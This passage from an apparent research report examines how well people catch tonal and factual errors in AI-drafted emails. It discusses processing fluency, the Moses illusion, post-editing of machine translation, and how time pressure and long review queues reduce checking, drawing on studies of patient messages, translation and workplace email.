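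The main evidence against this comes from ordinary correspondence. Pollmann and Roos asked people to choose an email they had received at work or in education and rate how positive or negative it seemed, then asked the sender how positive or negative it was meant to be. For the 61 emails with both ratings, senders' ratings averaged 6.92 on a nine-point scale and recipients' averaged 7.07. The researchers could rule out an average difference of more than half a point in either direction, and concluded that people interpret the tone of everyday email correctly. This challenges the management scholar Kris Byron's claim, in the Academy of Management's *You aren't as good at writing emails as you think you are*, that neutral emails often seem negative.

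Senders and recipients could still disagree about individual emails even though their average ratings were close, because an email that seemed harsher than its sender intended could cancel out one that seemed friendlier. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.38, and the published figures imply that the differences between them had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so gaps of one or two points must have been common. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each person gave a single rating from memory and most of the emails were fairly positive.

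The sample also probably favoured emails that had gone well. Participants had to feel comfortable contacting the sender, and both sides rated only 61 of the 361 emails. Recipients gave those 61 an average of 7.07, compared with 6.62 for the full set. The study is good evidence that recipients don't systematically read friendly workplace emails as hostile, but weaker evidence about refusals, complaints and corrections, where a tonal error is likely to do more damage.

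According to The Conversation's *It's all too easy to be offended by an innocent work email*, researchers asked 276 workers in New Zealand and Australia for an email that had conveyed or prompted negative emotion, and asked outside observers to read the same emails. Pollmann and Roos report that recipients rated the emails 5.09 on average on a seven-point scale of negativity, while observers rated them 4.5. In one case, an email required all staff to work at least two Sundays a month, which an outsider would read as an ordinary announcement about the rota, but the recipient was a churchgoer.

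A reviewer who doesn't know the recipient is in much the same position as those observers. Because the researchers chose emails that had already upset someone, the result doesn't show how often this happens. But it suggests that even a colleague who reads carefully would miss some of the offence, because the cause isn't in the text.

### Tone in drafts for patients

Lee's 201 drafts give some idea of how often tonal errors occur before review. The AI system built rapport well in 87 of them, for example by thanking the patient for an update, and badly in 35. It responded well to a patient's emotion in only nine drafts and inadequately in 17. One of the 17 ignored a patient's description of a long-standing emotional experience related to a condition. The system seems to have been better at generic politeness than at responding to one person's distress, although 26 examples are too few to establish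 the ratio of good to inadequate responses. The drafts came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, and current systems may make different mistakes.

The two physicians would have used at least part of about 53% of the drafts, but only 26% were free of communication faults. At least half of the drafts they were willing to use therefore had a fault they had identified. They could have fixed these faults by editing, and many were factual or practical rather than tonal. Still, a clinician's decision to use a draft doesn't show that its tone was right.

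The patient messages from Stanford offer some evidence that clinicians notice and reject cold drafts, though it is weak. Chen and colleagues found that "lack of empathy" was 4.0 percentage points less frequent in the drafts clinicians used than in those they discarded, and the used drafts also had a lower overall error rate. But this difference, like the others in the Stanford data, rests on only a handful of drafts. Clinicians may also prefer to answer distressed patients themselves, whatever the draft is like. The study also used an AI checker, rather than patients, to identify drafts that lacked empathy.

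One version of the checker received only the patient's message, the draft and details from the medical record. Another also received up to five earlier replies that clinicians had written to similar messages. With those examples, the relative frequency of "lack of empathy" rose from 6.7% to 8.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' own writing style may explain the increase. Reviewers may likewise find a draft less empathetic after reading several warm replies.

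The physician who labelled 100 of the drafts disagreed sharply with the checker about how well they communicated:

| Problems found in 100 drafts | Physician | Checker without examples | Checker with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication quality and readability | 16 | 37 | 32 |
| Clinical reasoning | 54 | 43 | 36 |

One explanation is that the physician missed faults. General carelessness is unlikely, because the physician found more problems with clinical reasoning than either version of the checker. But someone concentrating on whether advice is safe may pay less attention to how it sounds. Chen and colleagues consider this possible, and suggest that people may be better at noticing clinical nuance and AI systems better at identifying differences in style.

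The other explanation is that the checker was too strict. Chen and colleagues report that it often labeled straightforward instructions ambiguous or contradictory, and this was the problem it reported most often. Their sampling also inflates the checker's count relative to the physician's. Half of the 100 drafts they chose were ones the checker had flagged, although it had flagged only about a fifth of the collection, so the sample overrepresents its false alarms.

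Excessive strictness probably explains most of the gap. But Chen and colleagues treated the physician's labels as the correct answers, so their scoring could not reveal a problem the physician had missed. A patient who had to follow the instructions might agree with the checker. The communication category also includes clarity and readability, so even if the physician missed half the problems, the missed ones may have had little to do with tone.

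### Approving a draft in someone else's voice

The closest thing to a test of whether people catch the wrong voice comes from political writing. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write opinion paragraphs. An AI model then wrote another version of each paragraph from the writer's rating of the issue, bullet points or full text. The writers had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and mostly in minor ways.

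More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, the same writers seemed 7.8 points more confident in the AI-assisted versions, 9.6 points more optimistic, 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry. Apparent confidence rose by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed relatively unconfident, compared with 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident.

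The writers may have failed to notice these changes, or noticed and liked them. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63% of the time, and they generally welcomed help that made them seem clearer. But most said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, and the versions they approved made those views seem about 4.5 points more extreme.

To test whether ignorance was the cause, the researchers repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and warned some of them about such effects. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often the writers edited the AI version or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that writers' preference for AI text is unlikely to come from not knowing that such changes can happen. Writers may still have overlooked particular changes, because someone who knows that AI tends to exaggerate opinions can still miss a specific exaggeration.

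Averaged over 20 scales, readers' impressions shifted by about 10 points when the AI model had only a rating or bullet points to work from, and by 5 or 6 when it had the writer's full paragraph. An email tool that turns a one-line instruction into a whole message is closer to the first case, so it may need more attention to voice than one that polishes what Tom has already written. However, the people who rated the political paragraphs were strangers, whereas Tom's colleagues know how he usually writes and might notice a change that strangers could detect only by comparing averages.

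### How recipients judge AI-assisted email

A recipient may dislike an email because they know AI helped write it, even if the wording would otherwise suit them. The Warrington College of Business' *Should you use AI to write work emails* describes a study in which professionals read AI-written corrections, congratulations and apologies. Those who didn't know AI was involved considered all the messages positive. Those who did know found every ChatGPT message, and one from Google's writing tool, less sincere and caring. A reviewer can't catch this problem by reading the draft, because the wording is the same whether or not the recipient knows about the AI.

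*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) proposes that recipients treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. An apology normally suggests that the sender cared enough to write it, and a label showing that AI helped weakens that inference. If this account is right, the label should make people seem less warm when they send thanks or apologies, where warmth matters most, but not when they send boasts or accusations, which already signal coldness.

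Senders are poor judges of how readers react to AI-assisted writing. For *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 people emails from managers with the AI-written or AI-edited passages highlighted, according to USC Marshall, Cardon's business school. Participants thought AI-assisted writing was professional but trusted managers less when AI had contributed a medium or large amount. Coman explains in CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails* that the amount made little difference when participants rated their own use of AI.

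PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* reports that participants only imagined their own use of AI, and people might judge a real email of their own differently. Ordinary recipients also don't see the AI's contribution highlighted, and may never suspect it. But the study gives Tom a reason not to rely on his own reaction to an AI-drafted apology. He is likely to consider AI a helpful tool, but Mrs Ellison might take his use of it as a lack of interest if she found out.

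### An experiment with recipients as judges

None of these studies planted tonal errors in email drafts and counted how many the reviewers corrected. An experiment could do this by letting recipients decide what counts as an error. The experimenters would collect real messages, write a suitable reply to each, and make altered copies with the same facts, one with the wrong formality, one with too little or too much warmth, and one with unintended force. People in the recipient's position would each read one version and rate how well its tone suited them. An altered copy would count as containing a planted error only if its average rating were a set amount below the original's, such as two points on a nine-point scale.

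The panel could be fairly small. If ratings varied about as much as those Pollmann and Roos collected, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points, 20 people per version would give a standard error of about half a point for the difference between two averages. That is enough to confirm a two-point drop, but not to detect a half-point one.

Reviewers would then receive a mixture of sound and altered drafts, along with the earlier correspondence, and could send, edit or discard each one as they would at work. Some of the altered drafts should contain factual errors rather than tonal ones, so that reviewers don't look only for problems of tone. A new panel would rate the messages the reviewers sent. A reviewer would count as catching a tonal error if the message's rating returned to about the level of the original reply. The experimenters would also record when reviewers changed the tone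 of sound drafts, and the panel's ratings would show whether those changes did harm.

The same experiment could test whether knowing the intended meaning makes reviewers worse at judging tone. A random half of the reviewers would write a short instruction before seeing the draft, and the others would see only the draft and the correspondence. If Kruger and colleagues' explanation applies to AI drafts, the first group should catch fewer tonal errors. Afterwards, the experimenters could show each reviewer the remaining errors and ask which ones the reviewer had noticed. This would help to distinguish errors that reviewers missed from those they noticed but accepted.

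Only people who regularly correspond with the reviewer can judge whether a message sounds like the reviewer, so a panel can't rate errors of voice. A panel also lacks some of the context that a particular recipient has when reading an email. It could confirm that most customers dislike a curt reply to a complaint, but it would probably approve the announcement about Sunday shifts. To include errors like the one in that announcement, the experimenters would need ratings from the actual recipients, which would leave only one judge for each message.

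## Whether fluent prose hides mistakes

Tom's draft to Mrs Ellison gives the wrong delivery date in a sentence that is easy to read. Some researchers think this ease makes the mistake easier to miss. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Fluency Trap" in which readers keep trusting well-written text, even though AI systems can now write equally well about things that aren't true.

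The argument is that AI drafts read smoothly, and text that reads smoothly feels familiar and therefore true. People check a statement less carefully if it feels true, so reviewers would miss more errors in an AI draft than if the same errors appeared in clumsier prose. Psychologists call the feeling of ease processing fluency, and it can come from the wording or from something unrelated to the content, such as clear type. In Tom's case, it would mainly affect whether he suspects the date. If he looks up every delivery date however the sentence reads, the quality of the prose won't affect whether he catches a wrong one.

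### How smoothly AI text reads

For *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to rewrite 500 news articles in its own words without adding or leaving out any facts. It refused four, which left 496 pairs, each an original article and a rewrite with roughly the same content.

One of their measures was surprisal, which expresses how hard a word is to predict from the words before it. A language model estimates the probability P of each word, and the surprisal is

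S(word) = −log P(word | preceding words)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a one-in-two chance of coming next has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a one-in-1,024 chance has a surprisal of 10. After "your bookcase will be with you on 12", "June" has a low surprisal and "trombone" a very high one. People generally read predictable words faster, but a predictable word can still be wrong. "12 June" and "19 June" are about equally predictable, so the wrong date doesn't make Tom slow down.

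| Average per article | Original | AI rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Frequency of its words in English, per 1,000 | 7.3 | 6.7 | −7.6% |
| Number of words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |

The AI system's words were easier to predict, but they were also longer and rarer, which tends to slow readers down. The predicted reading time per word rose slightly, and the total fell by a second and a half only because the rewrites were shorter. These figures don't support the idea that AI prose is exceptionally easy to read.

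The reading times are also only predictions, from a model trained on recordings of people's eye movements as they read other texts. Nobody read the articles for this study or looked for errors in them. When Cekini and colleagues tested the model on new passages, its estimate of the average time per word was typically off by 15 or 16 milliseconds, more than four times the difference between the originals and the rewrites. Random errors would largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but the model could be consistently wrong about AI text because the people in the recordings read newspaper articles, encyclopedia passages and an Agatha Christie novel.

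News articles are also a high standard for comparison, because journalists write for a living. Without the AI system, Mrs Ellison would get whatever Tom typed between phone calls. An AI draft could be easier to read than Tom's writing even if it is no easier to read than a news article.

Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether AI text is easier to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who saw a human text and an AI text side by side found the AI one easier to read about 70% of the time. But in *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), a readability score rated the AI explanations of health information as more complex than the human ones.

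Part of the disagreement may arise because developers can make the same AI model's text easier or harder to read. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) steered a small language model towards words that people read quickly or slowly, then tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read its stories. Their reading times and difficulty ratings changed as intended. How smoothly a draft reads therefore depends on the tool that wrote it and on what the reviewer would otherwise be reading.

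### From ease to belief

*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) explains why people might believe a statement because it is easy to take in. People know from experience that familiar material is easier to take in, so they assume they have met an easy statement before. If they have, other people probably believe it, which is some reason to think it is true. This inference goes wrong when the statement is easy to take in for a reason other than familiarity.

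In one experiment, people were more likely to believe statements such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" when the colour of the type made them easy to read. In another, people were more likely to accept "woes unite foes" than "woes unite enemies". The second experiment is closer to what an AI system does to a draft, because the rhyme changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

The speed at which text appears on a screen may have a similar effect on judgements of quality. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) describes an experiment with AI text for creative writing and professional correspondence. Participants were most comfortable when the text appeared at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than average reading speed, and they also rated the text highest at that speed.

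*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) studied a task much closer to draft review, editing the abstracts of scientific papers. Participants were more confident in their edited version when they had started from an AI-written abstract, and most of this difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for how readable they found the text. But participants rated both readability and their own confidence, so someone pleased with the result may have rated both highly. Their confidence may also have been reasonable, because when editors didn't know who had written the original, reviewers were about as likely to accept abstracts that began as AI text as those that began as human text.

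In an experiment from *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed two scientific texts from one to another about a hundred times. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was cautious or assertive. It isn't clear that ease of reading was the reason, because the process also seems to have made cautious statements more definite. In an email, that change could itself be a factual error, for example if "should arrive on 19 June" became "will arrive on 19 June".

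Zhang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence about false AI text, but their results prove less than they suggest. They asked 81 people to rate short summaries on silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One of the false summaries traced silk to an emperor of the "Hua Dynasty", which never existed. Without labels, the false summaries averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

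The experiment shows that people without expert knowledge can't recognise a well-written fabrication by reading it. It doesn't establish that good writing was the cause, because Zhang and colleagues matched the false summaries to the true ones in length, tone and style and never tested a badly written version. Participants might have believed in the Hua Dynasty in that version too. The summaries also differed in topic. The unlabelled false ones were about silk and matcha, while the unlabelled true one was about quantum computing, which may sound less believable.

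Experience with AI drafts might also make reviewers less likely to believe a text because it is easy to read. Song and Schwarz note that a hard-to-read presentation should stop affecting people's judgement once they notice that it is causing the difficulty. By the same reasoning, Tom might learn to disregard good prose once he has seen that every draft is well written, including those with errors. It is unknown whether reviewers learn this.

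### The Moses illusion

Most people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", although they know it was Noah, an error called the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, who warned participants that some questions might be faulty. Participants still gave the expected wrong answer to 52.3% of the faulty questions. When the researchers moved the name to the start of the sentence and asked whether the statement was true or false, the figure fell to 26.5%.

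The illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead of Moses. According to Song and Schwarz, the best-supported explanation is that readers first check roughly whether a word fits, and inspect it carefully only if this raises a doubt. Moses passes because he is another Old Testament figure with a connection to water. Tom's "12 June" passes in the same way, whereas a delivery date in 1970 would be more likely to raise a doubt, as Nixon does.

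Song and Schwarz tested whether people inspect a question more carefully when it is harder to read. They gave 32 students the Moses question in either plain black type or a grey script font. Of the 17 who read the plain type, 15 (88%) answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 (53%) who read the script. In a second experiment, 60 students answered a question about what swallowed Joshua, although the man in the story is Jonah. The question misled 14 of the 30 who read it in plain type and 7 of the 30 who read it in script.

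The harder font also seems to have made some students doubt an answer they would otherwise have got right. Both experiments included a question with no error in it, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, 15 of 17 students correctly answered Switzerland in plain type, but only 8 of 15 did in script. Nobody called the question faulty, so these weren't false alarms in the strict sense. The drop in the second experiment was smaller and could be chance. A reviewer who finds a draft hard to read might similarly catch the wrong date but also change a refund period that was right.

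Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, repeated the first experiment online with 52 people. Among those they analysed, 23 of the 25 who read the plain type were misled (92%), compared with 18 of the 26 who read the script (69%). They report a p-value of 0.04, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.08. All three experiments point in the same direction, but they included only 143 people and two trick questions in total.

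### Font effects that failed to replicate

Larger studies have given little support to related claims about hard-to-read fonts. The most famous claim was that people solve more trick maths problems when the font is hard to read, because the difficulty makes them think harder. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the fonts slowed people down slightly but had no effect on the number of correct solutions.

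A harder font also failed to improve scores on logic problems when Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated an earlier experiment in *Many Labs 2*. The original experiment had found an improvement of 0.64 standard deviations. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the new estimate as −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.01. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* cites several studies that found no memory benefit from Sans Forgetica, a font designed to make text memorable.

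Some of the evidence is positive. *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a hard-to-read font makes people less likely to change their choice when the same options are worded differently. It found no reliable effect among 158 people in a laboratory but did find one in a larger sample.

These failures are a reason to be cautious about the Moses result, which comes from the same kind of small experiment. They don't refute it, because solving a trick maths problem takes reasoning, while noticing the Moses error may take only a second look. A font that slows people down might be enough to prompt that look, but this is speculation until someone repeats the Moses experiment with several hundred people and a range of questions.

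Even if the Moses result were reliable, it would show only that unusually difficult text can make readers more alert, not that an AI draft makes them less alert than an ordinary email does. Both usually appear in the same clear type. Cekini and colleagues found small differences in predicted reading time, which suggests that the contrast in wording may be much weaker than the contrast between plain type and grey script.

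### Errors in fluent machine translation

Translators have reviewed machine-written drafts for years, and the drafts have become much more fluent. In 2016 Google began to replace its statistical translation system with one based on neural networks. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared students in Japan who corrected the new system's translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs with students who had corrected the old system's translation of the same passage in 2014.

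| | Older system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the machine's version | 31 | 10 |
| Average number corrected | 24.1 (78%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The catch rate fell by about ten percentage points with the new system, as the argument about fluency predicts. But the students left fewer than half as many major errors in the text because the new system made fewer to begin with, so comparing the systems by catch rate alone would favor the worse one.

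The fall in the catch rate may have nothing to do with fluency. Yamada compared different students three years apart, and the two systems made different errors. The neural system may have stopped making the easy ones. Suppose the older translation contained ten errors as hard as the neural system's, of which students corrected 68%, and 21 easier ones, of which they corrected 82%. They would then have corrected about 24 of the 31, as they did in the study, even if fluent prose hid no errors.

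Comparing errors within the same translations partly avoids this problem. Yamada cites a study by Comparin and Mendes in which editors of machine translations from English into Italian correctly revised 85% of the errors. The editors reduced the number of awkward passages but left relatively many errors of meaning. Editors who notice rough wording first will have fewer reasons to pause when a draft is fluent.

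Knowledge of the subject also makes a large difference. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, examined French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. Researchers in the field correctly fixed 255 of 353 errors (72%) and left 68 untouched. A group of translators, linguists and students fixed 194 of 358 (54%) and left 131 untouched. The second group had more training in language but probably didn't know the technical terms. The researchers also had the advantage of often editing abstracts of their own papers. The second group had only four people, so one weak editor could have lowered its score considerably.

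The study compared three translation systems, though it wasn't designed to vary fluency. DeepL produced the best raw translations, but Systran's were slightly better after editing, with an average quality score of 89.7 out of 100 compared with 84.5 for DeepL's. About 90% of Systran's errors concerned language and terminology, compared with about three-quarters of DeepL's, and the rest were mostly errors of content. Editors may have produced better texts from Systran's output because more of its errors were visible. With only about two dozen annotated texts, the difference could also be due to chance.

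When Tom reviews email, he has to decide which sentences to look up, whereas a translator has the complete source beside the draft and is supposed to compare them line by line. A false sense that a sentence is fine could therefore do more harm in Tom's job than in a translator's.

### The lost warning of a typing slip

Fluent prose could also hide errors without making them feel true. If a colleague writes "Your bokcase will arive on 12 June", a reviewer may conclude that the colleague was in a hurry and check the date. Typos are a useful warning as long as people who type carelessly also tend to look things up carelessly. An AI system rarely makes typos, even when it has the date wrong, so the reviewer doesn't get that warning.

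Zhang and colleagues make a broader version of this argument, based on the theory of costly signals, which holds that a signal is reliable when it is hard to fake. Polished prose used to take education and editing, so it was some evidence of a competent writer. Now that it takes almost no effort with AI, competent and incompetent writers can produce text that looks the same.

This mechanism differs from processing fluency, which is how easy the text feels to read, because it depends on what readers infer about the writer. The misspelling "recieve" hardly slows readers down but suggests haste, while a long, unusual word used correctly slows them down without suggesting carelessness. Losing this warning should also matter most to reviewers who are used to checking colleagues' work, since people who have only reviewed AI drafts never had it.

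The closest thing to a test comes from machine translation. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people in the United States five translated news passages and asked how much they trusted each passage and the system that produced it. The fourth passage came in three versions: a good translation, a clumsy one, and a fluent one with the wrong meaning. After each rating, participants saw a human translation that would reveal any error. They reacted strongly to the clumsy version and much less to the misleading one.

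Readers therefore trust a system less when its writing is clumsy. But the clumsy passage was far worse than an email with two typos. Half of the people who understood all the other passages got a simple question about it wrong. Participants also rated their trust rather than looking for errors, so the experiment doesn't show that distrust would have led them to find any. And a typo can't make reviewers more suspicious if they miss it, as most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed the misspelled name of a medicine.

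The Atlassian study of 903 office workers comes closest to testing the whole argument, and it is better evidence that polish hides problems than any of the evidence for the separate steps. The flaws in the proposal stayed the same while its polish varied, and people who read the polished version flagged the flaws less often. The study doesn't show why. The polished version may have seemed truer, it may have lacked the slips that make readers wary, or it may have looked so finished that people hesitated to criticise it.

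No published experiment seems to have planted the same factual errors in emails with and without typos. Researchers could separate the two mechanisms by preparing four versions of each draft, in plain or difficult wording and with or without a couple of harmless typos. If easy reading hides errors, reviewers should catch more factual errors in the difficult wording. If typos put reviewers on guard, they should catch more in the versions with typos, even when the wording is plain. Some drafts would need to have no factual errors, to show whether reviewers had become more discerning or only more suspicious.

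Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the font studies. Suppose each person reviews one faulty draft, reviewers normally catch a third of wrong dates, and adding misspellings raises that by ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the experimenters would need about 370 people with misspellings in their drafts and 370 without, which is fewer in total than Atlassian recruited.

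## Time pressure and the cost of checking

Even if Tom doubts the delivery date in a draft, he needs time to look it up in the order system. Mrs Ellison may need an answer by noon. Or he may have no deadline but a queue of 50 drafts, so every minute he spends on one delays the rest. Or it may be ten to five, with one draft left, and he skips the check because he wants to go home.

A manager can postpone a deadline or hire someone to shorten a queue, but neither would change how a reviewer who wants to finish checks a draft at ten to five. Experiments mostly study deadlines, because a timer is easy to add to a screen. They provide much less evidence about queues and hardly any about the wish to finish.

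### Judging AI advice against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested 316 people on logic puzzles in which they had to choose a medicine for a sick alien. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a passable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Everyone worked for 20 minutes. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw timers, one of which allowed 60 seconds for each puzzle.

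| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong or merely passable advice, shown before they answered | 41% | 59% |
| Followed such advice, shown after they had given a first answer | 36% | 44% |
| Time per puzzle, advice shown first | 76 s | 41 s |
| Average score, advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Average score without AI | 66% | 51% |

Reviewing a draft resembles the version with the advice first, because Tom usually sees the draft before working out his own reply. If rejecting faulty advice counts as catching it, the timers reduced the catch rate from 59% to 41%. The average score fell by only three points, because people who followed the advice in a hurry were usually right. A shop that monitored only the average quality of its emails could therefore miss a large fall in its catch rate.

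In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the timers appeared and disappeared every five minutes and didn't clearly increase reliance on faulty advice. One reason may be that people who had worked with a timer kept about the same pace after it was gone. If reviewers do this too, being rushed in the morning could affect how they check drafts that afternoon, even when they have more time.

The puzzles involved no prose, and everything needed to solve them was on the screen. Tom has to open another system to check a date, which gives him more reason to skip the check when he is busy. But once he has the order open, comparing two dates is much easier than solving a puzzle.

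Experts also seem to rely more on AI when they are short of time, though the effect may be small. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgements in about 7% of cases. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

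*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which seems to analyse the same 560 estimates, measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI system's figure) to 1 (adopting it). The average rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it. If an expert's own estimate was 40% and the AI system's was 60%, this increase would move the expert's final answer from about 50% to 51%.

Time pressure sometimes makes people rely less on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the AI system's recommendation. Giving them less time to revise their answer usually made them rely on the recommendation less. This may be because people in a hurry keep whatever answer they already have, which in draft review is the AI system's rather than their own.

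### Time limits in tasks with text

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used a task closer to office work. They gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether the town should accept the polluter's offer. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only at the start or the end, and some not at all.

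The extra 20 minutes raised the average essay score from 2.75 to 5.76 for people without the chatbot, but only from 3.49 to 4.71 for those who had it throughout. With more time, people who had the chatbot from the start also consulted hardly any more of the documents while writing. The chatbot contained no planted errors, so the experiment did not measure how often people catch them. But it gives some reason to doubt that Tom would spend extra time in the order system just because his manager allowed it.

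*Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes a similar problem at hackathons, events where teams build software against a deadline. Some participants preferred AI-written code in small pieces they could review, but under pressure they accepted larger pieces and checked them less. They had to build, debug, check and present within the same few hours, and checking seems to have been among the first things they cut.

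A direct test would plant errors in text and vary how much time reviewers have. Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (*Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, 2026) have designed an experiment of this kind, in which people review literature containing invented citations and misleading conclusions while software logs what they check. Until such a test has been done with email, the fall from 59% to 41% is only a rough guide to how a deadline might affect Tom's catch rate.

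### What a minute of checking costs

Checking a queue of short drafts can take longer than reading it. Cekini and colleagues predicted an average reading time of about 233 milliseconds a word for AI-written news articles. At that rate, a 120-word draft takes 28 seconds to read, and fifty such drafts take 23 minutes. That is enough time to read each draft once at an ordinary pace, without looking anything up or changing a word. One minute of checking per draft raises the total to 73 minutes, with more than two-thirds of it spent on checking.

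Whether Tom would do better to write the emails himself depends on how long his own replies take. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, recorded how long physicians in San Diego spent on messages from patients. Before the physicians had AI drafts, those who later received them took a median of about 70 seconds to write and send a reply, typically of 40 or 50 words. If Tom writes at that speed, the totals are:

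| | One message | 50 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 120-word draft | 28 s | 23 min |
| Read the draft and check it for a minute | 88 s | 73 min |
| Write a short reply from memory | 70 s | 58 min |
| Look things up for a minute and write a short reply | 130 s | 108 min |

Writing is quicker than careful review if Tom already knows the answer. If he would have to look up the delivery date anyway, the draft saves him 42 seconds, as long as he doesn't have to edit it. In general, a draft saves time when

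R + C + E < L + W

where R is the time to read the draft, C the time to check it, E the time to edit it, L the time Tom would spend looking things up for his own reply, and W the time he would spend writing it. With R at 28 seconds and W at 70, checking and editing together can take up to 42 seconds longer than the research he would have done himself. A long draft can use up this margin by including facts that he would have left out of a short reply, since he has to check those too.

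The table also shows how an office can overestimate the time drafts save. If Tom used to look things up and write each reply, and now only reads the draft and sends it, he saves 102 seconds per message, but 60 of those seconds come from skipping the checking.

Even a conscientious reviewer can run out of time when the queue is long. If Tom has an hour for 50 drafts, he has 44 seconds left to check each one after reading it. With 100 drafts he has eight seconds, which probably isn't enough to open an order. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where mistakes have very serious consequences, makes the same argument about review capacity in general. It adds that handing the checking to another AI system doesn't remove the limit, because an accountable person then has to verify that system's work.

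Tom may also become less accurate as he works through the queue. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) cites research in which attention and accuracy declined during long checking tasks. Its own experiment had only ten questions, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, to keep participants focused. Its results therefore describe fresher reviewers than an office would have at the end of a 73-minute queue.

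### What message systems recorded

Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteers among the San Diego physicians to receive AI drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 physicians who hadn't volunteered. Reading time ran from opening the patient's message to starting a reply, and reply time ran from starting the reply to sending it.

| | Estimated change with access to drafts | 95% confidence interval |
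|---|---|---|
| Reading time | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Reply time | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

The volunteers' median reading time had been about 26 seconds, so the increase was roughly six seconds a message. The fall in reply time would save about four seconds but could easily be due to chance. The drafts therefore didn't noticeably save time overall, although the physicians sent longer replies.

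Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that physicians may have spent part of the extra reading time looking for invented content. But six seconds is only enough to read about 25 words at 233 milliseconds a word, and two of the drafts they published were 103 and 160 words long. Physicians may have skimmed the drafts or ignored many of them. They may also have read some after clicking the button to start from the draft, which would count as reply time. One physician who liked the drafts still worried about missing inaccuracies because of a busy workload.

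*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in a large New York health system. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, and turnaround time was 6.76% shorter when they did. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that this saved about 20 seconds per reply. The professionals chose when to use a draft, so they may have used them mainly for messages that were quick to answer anyway.

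The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. TechTarget's account suggests that the 19.4% is a share of replies rather than of all messages. If so, only four of the roughly 20 replies per 100 messages began with a draft, which saved about 80 seconds in total.

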